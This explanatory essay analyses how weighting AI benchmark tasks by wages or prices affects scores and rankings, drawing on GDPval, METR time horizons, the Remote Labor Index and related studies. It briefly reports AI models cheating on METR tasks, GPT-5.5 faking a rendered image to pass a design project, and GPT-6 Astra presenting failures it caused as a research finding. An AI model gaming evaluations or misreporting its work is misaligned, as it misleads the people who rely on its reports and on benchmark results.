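AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

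Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. By the same count, the most resolved in any previous year was four.

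An index could cover every American occupation and weight each by its wage bill. If AI went from doing none of mathematicians' work to doing all of it, this index would rise by 0.0024 percentage points. It would rise by the same amount if AI became able to do an extra 0.06% of the work of general and operations managers. Adding all the work of college and university mathematics teachers would bring the rise to 0.043 points, but much of their work is teaching, which proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't involve. A single proof is also only one of the many things mathematicians do, so the effect of the November result would be even smaller.

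Pricing the proof as a task gives a very different answer. The usual formula, hours times hourly rate, doesn't work because no person had finished the task, so nobody knows how many hours it takes. The only obvious price is the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered since 2000. That would pay one mathematician at the average salary for less than eight years, although generations of mathematicians had tried to find a proof. If the Remote Labor Index included the proof at this price, the proof would make up 87% of the index's total dollar value. The same result could therefore dominate a price-weighted score but count for almost nothing in an index weighted by wage bill, and neither weight would be based on how hard the proof was.

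Mathematicians would not qualify under GDPval's selection rule. Their total wages are about a seventh of concierges' total wages, and concierges qualified only because real estate has few large digital occupations. In professional, scientific and technical services, mathematicians' total wages would have to be more than 400 times as large to match those of the smallest occupation selected. Mathematics teachers have higher total wages than concierges, but education isn't one of GDPval's nine sectors.

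The builders of such an index can reply that they did not design it to measure discoveries. OpenAI presents GDPval as a test of economically valuable tasks and calls it an early step, with more occupations and more interactive work to follow. An index weighted by wage bill, taken as a measure of labor cost, should barely move when AI proves a theorem. If AI did all the work of the 2,030 mathematicians for free, their employers would save about $262 million a year, which is less than American employers spend on wages in 15 minutes of a standard working year. If the index had jumped in November 2026, it would have greatly exaggerated those savings.

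The reply doesn't help anyone who reads the index as a measure of capability. The index might well have risen during 2026 anyway, since models that improve at mathematics often improve at office work too, and Zhu found that scores on very different benchmarks usually rise together. But the improvement at office work would have caused the rise. If two models were equally good at office work and only one could prove the Riemann hypothesis, their index scores would be practically identical.

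## Whether highly paid tasks are harder for AI

Even if pay followed cognitive demand perfectly, a price-weighted score would measure capability only if AI systems failed more often at work that demands more of people. A task's price is the number of hours it takes multiplied by an hourly rate. AI systems usually do worse on longer tasks, although the size of the drop varies widely with the kind of work. Few studies have looked at whether they also do worse on tasks with higher hourly pay.

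### Longer tasks

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rate against human experts was highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The experts did the long tasks too, so length appears to have harmed the models' work more than theirs.

The evidence from OmegaUse-OfficeVal supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Both people and models scored lower on the office tasks that took people longer, but part of the drop may come from the grading, because a longer task has more requirements to miss. Zhou and colleagues report that the best model averaged 17.91 points, about two-thirds of the human score.

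METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses task length as its scale of capability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. For most tasks, METR times skilled professionals and averages their successful attempts. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve:

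ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.5, with time in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is about 9 minutes. A system with a one-hour 50% horizon may therefore be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

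Horizons have grown very quickly. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

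The longest horizons are also the least certain, partly because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier test took people 16 hours or more. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

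### How well human time predicts AI failure

The time a task takes people predicts AI failure well across METR's full range of tasks, but much less well among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

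METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

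A benchmark that uses hours in its weights can give longer tasks more weight even when they are no harder for AI. At the same hourly rate, a 30-minute task costs 15 times as much as a 2-minute task, but AI systems fail at the two about equally often.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had no reliable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for such problems changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

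METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. A benchmark that multiplied hours by pay would give the whole job a thousand times the weight of one problem, even though none of the problems is harder than the first.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, found a much weaker relationship between task length and failure. It covers 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve written work. A language model wrote realistic examples of each task, 41 models answered them, and people with experience of the job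 judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits.

On average, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the acceptance rate by only 6.6 percentage points. On the study's fitted curve, models complete about 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of ten-hour tasks, which cost ten times as much at the same hourly rate. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's data, they got a slope four times as steep.

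The researchers think the kind of work is an important reason for the difference, since many jobs involve open-ended writing with no single right answer. Errors in the reported times could also flatten the curve, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. The study's format may also make long tasks easier. Each example contained all the necessary information in about 150 words, and models could write at most 700 words in reply. Much work that takes a person a week doesn't fit within those limits.

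The relationship between task length and AI success also varied between fields. It was not statistically significant in about half of the 22 job families, including law. The number of hours a task takes is therefore a reasonable guide to its difficulty for AI in software, but a poor one for much other written work.

### Higher hourly pay

GDPval's results could be used to test directly whether AI does worse at better-paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates for each of the 44 occupations, and the median wage for each is public. In some occupations all the models did poorly, while in others several came close to matching the experts. But the researchers don't appear to have compared these results with pay.

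GDPval's results by sector can't show whether highly paid tasks are harder for AI. The best models came close to parity in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but GDPval's retail sector includes general and operations managers, who earn about twice the average American wage. The retail result therefore doesn't show that models do best at low-paid work.

GDPval also includes experts' difficulty ratings and a dollar value for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues summarize the two separately but do not seem to have published the correlation between them. A positive correlation might show only that experts rate long tasks as difficult, because within an occupation a task's dollar value depends only on hours. Comparing the ratings with hourly rates would be a better test of whether pay follows cognitive demand. Comparing them with win rates would show whether the tasks that experts consider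 hard are also hard for AI.

The best available evidence on hourly pay comes from the job families in Mertens and colleagues' study. The table lists the seven highest-paid families, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in order of AI success.

| Job family | AI success rate | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
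| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Average of the other 15 families | 65.0% | 5.7 hours |

Of the 22 families, the six with the lowest success rates are all among the seven best paid. Those seven average 56%, nine percentage points below the rest. Their tasks are also longer, but given the study's average relationship between task length and success, the extra length would explain only about three of the nine points. Models therefore seem to fail somewhat more often at the written tasks of well-paid occupations, even after a rough adjustment for task length.

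There are several reasons not to read too much into this gap:

- Mertens and colleagues told the language model that wrote the examples to match their difficulty to the occupation's usual education and training. Occupations that require more education, which tend to pay more, may have received harder examples by design.
- Lawyers judged the legal answers and repair workers judged the repair answers. If lawyers are stricter, legal work will look harder for AI than it is.
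- The study covers only the parts of a job that a model can do in writing. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate, at 69.0%, but this doesn't mean that a language model can repair a boiler.

The gap is also far too small to justify using pay as a measure of difficulty. Healthcare has about four times the hourly rate of natural science in the American half of $OneMillion-Bench, yet Mertens and colleagues found that models did ten points better on healthcare practitioners' tasks than on scientists'. There is no clear pattern among the other 15 families. Repair workers earn much more than people who prepare and serve food, but models did slightly better on the repair workers' tasks.

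The models in the study date from June 2023 to August 2025, so current success rates are probably higher. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, which suggests that the differences between families may have changed less than the success rates.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use the company's model Claude, has compared success with education instead of pay. In its January 2026 report, Claude's success rate was 66% on tasks that need a college degree and 70% on tasks that need less than a high school education. Claude itself assessed these conversations, and people may avoid giving it tasks they expect it to fail. Still, the small difference is further evidence that the education a task requires is a weak guide to whether AI will fail at it.

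### Moravec's observation

Some tasks that almost everyone finds easy have been very hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People don't notice how much computation it takes to recognize a cup and pick it up.

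Pay depends partly on how many people can do a job. Most people can see and move around, so employers rarely have to pay much for those abilities alone. Cleaning can therefore be low-paid but hard to automate, while machines can easily do calculations that people are paid well to do. If a benchmark included physical work, weighting its tasks by pay could rank them in nearly the reverse order of their difficulty for machines.

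Benchmarks of digital work still test perception, although they leave out movement. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost most often because of poor formatting. More than half the PDF files it produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. An office assistant would notice most of these errors by looking at the page.

Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, serious PowerPoint errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because GPT-5 had not checked its files, and better instructions were enough to fix them.

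GPT-5 was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors in GDPval, so its formatting problems didn't reflect a general lack of ability. A model can do the hard part of a task well and still fail at a part most people would find easy.

The time a task takes people is also a weaker guide to its difficulty for AI when the task involves perception. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. A person may need an hour to watch a recording because it lasts an hour, even if nothing in it is hard to understand.

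### Missing context and other people

A task can become harder for AI without any change in what the worker earns. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, on average, by removing details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. If a benchmark builder kept the same estimate of hours, the short and long versions of a task would have the same price.

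A model can sometimes get missing details by asking for them. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent workplace requests from nine occupations and withheld information it needed. Most often, the agent asked for only part of what was missing, yet it still completed many of the tasks. The test may overstate the agent's ability, since the same model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the scenarios, did the work and played the user.

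In a company, the person who has the missing information may be busy, unwilling to share it or wrong. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty organizational rather than technical. In its example, a human resources employee has to work out when a group of workers officially joined a company that has since merged with another. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict or be confidential.

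Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for organizational difficulties, such as dependence on other people's work, scattered information, limited authority and conflicting interests. Only 118, or 23%, claimed to include any of these, and work with colleagues was nearly absent. Two of the researchers work at the data company Mercor. The count shows that benchmarks rarely test this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how well AI systems would do at it.

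Pay probably reflects some organizational difficulty, since employers reward social skills and managers earn more than most of the people they manage. But a benchmark builder can remove this difficulty from a task, like the physical demands of nursing, and still price the task at the full hourly rate. If an AI system gets the finished figures for a budget and only has to make a spreadsheet, the price still includes the manager's skill at getting four departments to agree on them.

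Epoch AI's staff tested AI on work that included more of its usual context, first on a small scale in February 2026. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger trial, which covered tasks the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

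The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low length limit on other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

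Programmers usually earn much more than graphic designers, so hourly pay would have been a misleading guide to how hard the tasks in this trial were for AI. But the trial was small and limited to one organization, and the results can change quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

METR's November update contains similar evidence about judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in much of coding and mathematics. A mathematician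 may earn the same hourly rate for proving a theorem as for choosing which theorem to work on, but a computer can check only the proof.

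## How weighting by pay changes scores and rankings

The Remote Labor Index and OmegaUse-OfficeVal both report results with and without weighting tasks by price. AI systems scored lower with the weights on both tests. This could mean that expensive tasks are harder for AI, but a few very expensive projects can produce the same drop by chance, and on the office tasks the drop comes mostly from the length of the work.

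### Where the difference comes from

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for a price-weighted score by the number of tasks gives

weighted score = mean(w × s) / mean(w)

where w is a task's price and s is the result on it. The covariance of w and s is mean(w × s) − mean(w) × mean(s), so

weighted score − plain score = Cov(w, s) / mean(w)

In the earlier three-task example, the average price is $333.33, and model X completes two of the three tasks. If its successes were unrelated to price, they would be worth two-thirds of $333.33 per task, or $222.22. They are worth only $133.33 per task because X fails the most expensive one. The shortfall of $88.89 is the size of the covariance between success and price. Dividing it by $333.33 gives 26.7 percentage points, which lowers X's score from 66.7% to 40%.

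There is a shortcut for tests that only record success or failure:

weighted score / plain score = average price of completed tasks / average price of all tasks

X's two tasks cost $200 on average, which is 60% of $333.33, so its weighted score is 60% of its plain score.

The identity also shows why a weak relationship between price and success can have a large effect. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so

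weighted score − plain score = r × CV × SD(s)

where r is the correlation between price and success, SD(s) is the standard deviation of the results, and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In GDPval, the dollar values have a CV of 3.31. If a model completed half the tasks, and its success had a correlation of −0.1 with dollar value, price weights would lower its score from 50% to 33%. Yet dollar value would account for only 1% of the variation in its results. The experts' difficulty ratings have a CV of just 0.29, so weighting by them with the same correlation would lower the score to 48.6%.

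### Freelance projects and dollars earned

Mazeika and colleagues published results for six AI agents in October 2025. Manus, from the company Butterfly Effect, completed the most projects and earned the most money. The project counts in the table are each percentage multiplied by 240, the total number of projects.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars | Average price of completed projects |
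|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Every agent's share of the dollars was less than half its automation rate. The projects they completed were cheap compared with the overall average of $633. (About 5% of projects have no price, so some of the averages in the last column may be slightly too low.)

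This is weaker evidence than it seems that expensive projects are harder. A few large projects pull the average up, and an agent that completed six projects at random would usually miss them. If prices follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the reported mean and median, there is more than a 25% chance that six random projects would bring in $1,720 or less. The other agents don't add much independent evidence, because several of them may have completed the same projects.

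The kind of work could also explain the pattern. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Freelancers may charge little for a logo or a sound effect because it's quick to make, while AI does well at such tasks because developers have trained models on many images and sounds.

Weighting by price also reversed the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 completed one more project but earned $322 less. GPT-5's earnings differed by the same amount depending on the software it used. Mazeika and colleagues ran it once with a command line and once with a graphical desktop, and the table shows the better run. With the desktop, GPT-5 completed only two projects but earned $858, the same amount Grok 4 earned from five.

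Even two measures of savings on the same projects can weight those projects differently. Autoflation compares total costs, so expensive projects count for more. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a "cost savings" measure that averages the percentage saved on each project, so all projects count equally. In the earlier bundle of $100, $200 and $700 projects, an agent that does only the $200 project, for $5, produces autoflation of 19.5% but cost savings of 32.5%. A buyer who wants to know how much less the whole bundle costs needs the autoflation figure.

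### The latest results

Automation rates have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of about one project.

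Some of the improvement came from a better setup for the agents. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized the work, and the first one revised it.

None of these announcements includes dollars earned, which are hard to estimate from the automation rate alone. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% corresponds to about 99 projects. If prices are log-normal, the cheapest 99 projects make up about 4% of the total value and the most expensive 99 about 90%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range between them is wide. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could easily swap places in a ranking by dollars, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 did.

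The October 2025 pattern may not have lasted. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. Longer projects in this benchmark usually cost more, so project length no longer seems to lower the weighted score, though hourly rates still could.

Dollars earned has also become a poorer guide to clients' savings. An attempt cost only $2.34 on average in the first tests, so an agent that earned $200 saved a client nearly $200. The July tests allowed spending of up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If an attempt used the full $150, completing a $200 project would save the client only $50, and a $100 project would lose money. Most attempts were meant to finish below the limit, so typical savings should be larger.

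### Office tasks weighted by time and by price

Zhou and colleagues report three scores for each model, which lets readers separate the effect of hours from that of hourly rates. Dividing the weighted sums by total hours or total price puts all three scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Equal weights | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior workers (best submission) | 27.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
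| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 11.2 |

Weighting tasks by price lowers every score, because both people and models did worse on the expensive tasks. This partly supports the idea that harder tasks have higher prices. But the best-scoring model, GLM-5.2, scored 64% as high as the junior workers without the weights and 65% as high with them, so its score fell by almost the same proportion as theirs.

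Price is hours times hourly rate, and the covariance identity works for each step. Moving from equal weights to time weights shows the effect of hours. Moving from time weights to price weights then shows whether a system did worse on tasks with higher hourly rates:

price-weighted score − time-weighted score = Cov(rate, s) / mean(rate)

Here each task counts in proportion to its hours when calculating the covariance and the mean.

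This second step raises the scores of GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.6 by about half a point. It hardly changes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score and lowers MiniMax M3's by two points. Weighting by hours therefore accounts for the whole drop in the three leading models' scores, and these models did slightly better on tasks that pay more per hour. The junior workers' score fell by 2.3 points in the second step, which suggests that the better-paid tasks were harder for people.

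If this pattern held more widely, hourly pay would be some guide to a task's cognitive demand but little guide to its difficulty for AI. But the pattern comes from only 100 tasks, and experts estimated most of the prices partly from how complex the tasks looked.

The weights also change which model ranks first. GLM-5.2 leads with equal weights, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads with either time or price weights. GLM-5.2 drops to fourth by time and third by price, while MiniMax M3 rises from last to third by time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model with the best average isn't necessarily the one that does the most valuable work.

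The distribution of scores gives a partial explanation. GLM-5.2 scored above 50 on 14% of tasks, more than any other model, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored zero on the fewest, 38%. The identity implies that GLM-5.2's good results were more concentrated in short, low-priced tasks. But the differences between the two models are small. GLM-5.2 leads by 0.4 points with equal weights, less than half of one perfectly completed task, and Qwen3.7-Plus leads by $13 with price weights, or about two average tasks.

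### How many tasks a weighted score depends on

Very unequal weights make a score depend on a few tasks, however many the test contains. Suppose results vary by the same amount on every task and are independent of one another. If v is the variance of one result, an equally weighted average of n tasks has a variance of v / n. A weighted average has a variance of v × Σw² / (Σw)². The two are equal when the number of equally weighted tasks is

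effective number = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / (1 + CV²)

Patwardhan and colleagues don't weight GDPval's results by dollar value. If they did, Kish's effective sample size, a measure from survey statistics, would be about 110 tasks instead of 1,320. The tasks' dollar values have a mean of $391.44 and a standard deviation of $1,296.67, which is 3.31 times the mean, so the effective sample size is 1,320 / (1 + 3.31²).

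| Test | Weight | Number of tasks | CV | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set | Difficulty rating | 1,320 | 0.29 | 1,219 |
| GDPval, full set | Hours | 1,320 | 2.86 | 144 |
| GDPval, full set | Dollar value | 1,320 | 3.31 | 110 |
| GDPval, public subset | Dollar value | 220 | 1.50 | 67 |
| Remote Labor Index | Price | 228 | about 3 | about 23 |

The figures for the Remote Labor Index cover only the projects that have a price and assume that those prices are log-normally distributed. The index's $22,500 project alone limits the effective number of projects to at most 36, whatever the other prices are.

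Differences in hours cause most of the concentration of weight in a few GDPval tasks. Weighting the full set's 1,320 tasks by hours alone makes them equivalent to 144 equally weighted tasks, and adding hourly rates lowers that to 110. The full set has six times as many tasks as the public subset, but with dollar weights it would be equivalent to only 1.6 times as many equally weighted tasks, because it contains more extreme values.

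One GDPval task is worth $32,028.70, or 6.2% of the total. Removing it would raise the effective number of tasks from 110 to 168. A model's pay-weighted score would depend heavily on this task, whose weight would depend on an expert's estimate of how long it takes.

Weighting tasks by pay makes scores much less precise. For a model that completes half the tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points with equal weights and 9.3 points with dollar weights. A dollar-weighted benchmark would need twelve times as many tasks, with the same spread of prices, to reduce its margin to 2.7 points.

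This matters when the tasks are a sample of some larger body of work, as they are in any test of capability. A firm that pays for exactly the tasks in the test doesn't have a sampling problem. If one project takes up 16% of its budget, the firm should give that project 16% of the weight.

Weighting by pay also makes grading errors more serious. If evaluators wrongly accepted an agent's work on the $22,500 project, the agent's recorded earnings would rise by 13 times what Manus earned in total. Mazeika and colleagues checked every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked successful, because autoflation is sensitive to such errors.

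Automated grading would make wrongly accepted projects more common. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a crude 3D model. A judge would notice the fake only by opening the model. The AI judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but a price-weighted total would also depend on which projects it wrongly accepted.

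### Why weights may hardly matter

Researchers have long argued that the choice of weights rarely changes results much when the scores being added rise and fall together. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that two totals of the same positively correlated scores, each using different positive weights, become almost perfectly correlated as the number of scores grows. Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing a regression's estimated weights with equal ones usually loses little accuracy. In 1979 Robyn Dawes reported that formulas with random weights of the right sign could predict outcomes such as students' grades better than human judges.

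For AI benchmarks, the effective number shows how far this argument goes. Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ across models, and all the scores have the same spread. The correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one is then

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)]

where n is the number of scores and m is the effective number. With twelve benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.79, as in Zhu's data, even putting all the weight on one benchmark would leave a correlation of 0.90 with the plain average.

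Scores on individual tasks correlate much less closely than scores on whole benchmarks, but there are more tasks. If ρ were only 0.1 between tasks (an invented figure), GDPval's dollar-weighted total would still correlate at 0.96 with its unweighted total. For the Remote Labor Index, where the effective number of tasks is 23, the correlation would be 0.86. Having many tasks can therefore make up for weak correlations between them, but less so when the weight is concentrated in a few tasks.

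The formula is too optimistic if models specialize. Wage weights favor whole fields, such as healthcare, over others, such as natural science, rather than falling on tasks at random. A model that is unusually good at medicine would score higher on all the heavily weighted medical tasks at once.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the same model stays first when the leading models are close. Across the five models in OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the equally weighted and price-weighted scores have a correlation of 0.89, but they rank different models first. With time weights, the correlation is only 0.53. Someone separating good models from bad ones can often ignore the weights, but they matter when choosing between the top two.

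### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

Zhu's August 2026 study provides the most thorough evidence on how closely benchmark scores move together. It uses a July 6 snapshot of a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models under uniform conditions. Zhu kept 421 model configurations (models with a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) that had scores on enough of the twelve benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve. The four economic benchmarks were GDPval, Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line), and two tests of conversational agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking.

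Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and passing thresholds before the analysis. Zhu first tested for a separate economic factor after removing the effect of models' release dates. A factor had to explain more shared variation than random data of the same size would produce, and only one did. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped on one of them. But no statistical rule supported three factors, and the three were strongly correlated, so Zhu treats the grouping as exploratory.

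In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking but uncertain for τ²-Bench. Using three factors improved predictions with linear methods but worsened them with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate. Predictions for the eight other benchmarks improved slightly more on average. The test let the economic benchmarks help predict one another, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test of whether they add anything.

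These results support applying Wilks's argument to wage weights at the level of whole benchmarks. Giving GDPval more weight than a science test would change the overall ranking of these 96 configurations only modestly. The study provides less evidence about weights within a benchmark, because it contains no results for individual tasks.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. On an older leaderboard, Kearns found that removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, a score that put all its weight on one of twelve benchmarks would have a correlation of only 0.72 with the plain average. A firm usually chooses between models released around the same time, so the weights may matter more to it than they do across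 the whole leaderboard.

Weights can also change the level of an index without changing the ranking. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination (test material that may have leaked into training data) left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. Manus came first in the Remote Labor Index both by projects, with a score of 2.5%, and by dollars, with 1.2%. If both measures doubled every three months, the one based on dollars would reach any given level about three months later.

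## What a better weighting would need

A benchmark builder who wants to improve on price weights first has to decide what the score should measure, because a weight that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. For example, extra pay for night shifts raises a task's labor cost without making the task more difficult. The table lists four quantities that a weighted score could measure, with a possible weight for each and evidence that would test that weight.

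| Quantity | Possible weight | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor cost | Hours times the employer's full hourly cost | Savings of firms that adopt the AI system |
| Cognitive demand | Ratings of what the task requires, or the training people need for it | Success rates of people with different training |
| AI difficulty | Estimates from the results of many AI systems | Failures of new systems on new tasks |
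| Social value | Price plus the effect on other people | Studies of who benefits from the work, and by how much |

To measure labor cost, task prices need only small corrections, such as including benefits consistently and updating old prices. Estimates of social value are still too rough to weight individual tasks. Most of the available methods concern cognitive demand and AI difficulty.

### Estimating difficulty from AI results

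Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from the results of AI systems instead of the time people take.

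Epoch AI uses the formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports a 90% credible interval for every other model. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The method can compare models that took different tests. If one model scores 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and another scores 50% on one with a difficulty of 150, the second model is 10 points more capable, though an ordinary average would give both the same score.

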